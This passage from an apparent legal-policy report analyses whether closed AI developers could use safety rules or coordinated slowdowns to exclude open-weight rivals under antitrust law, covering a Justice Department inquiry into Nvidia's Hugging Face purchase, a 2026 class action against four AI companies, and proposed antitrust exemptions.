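| Agreement to deny hosting | Almost certainly prohibited by Article 101, with *Wouters* unavailable |
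| Dominant firm's ban on training rivals | Possible abuse under Article 102; courts usually presume dominance at a 50% share, but the firm can try to justify the ban as protecting its investment |

### Complaints and investigations in 2025 and 2026

No known antitrust complaint, investigation or agency statement from 2025 or 2026 accuses closed developers of using a safety rule to exclude open-weight ones. The closest official action concerns Nvidia, which supports open weights. The Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' chips, clouds and models. American merger law lets the government challenge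 a purchase that may substantially reduce competition, so the department could act before Nvidia excluded anyone. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the department may take no action.

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Much of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according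 to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *Noerr* would protect such requests.

The complaint does not concern open weights, and public statements of support are weak evidence that the companies made a binding commitment. If the leading closed developers did slow down together, open-weight developers might benefit from the extra time to catch up. They would suffer only if the agreement also restricted something they needed, such as hosting.

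Congress could make some of these agreements lawful. Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, while Altman said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for exchanging test results would pose little threat to open-weight developers, but an exemption that also covered agreements on which models to release or host could let closed developers adopt the private standard or the hosting boycott described above without risking an antitrust suit.
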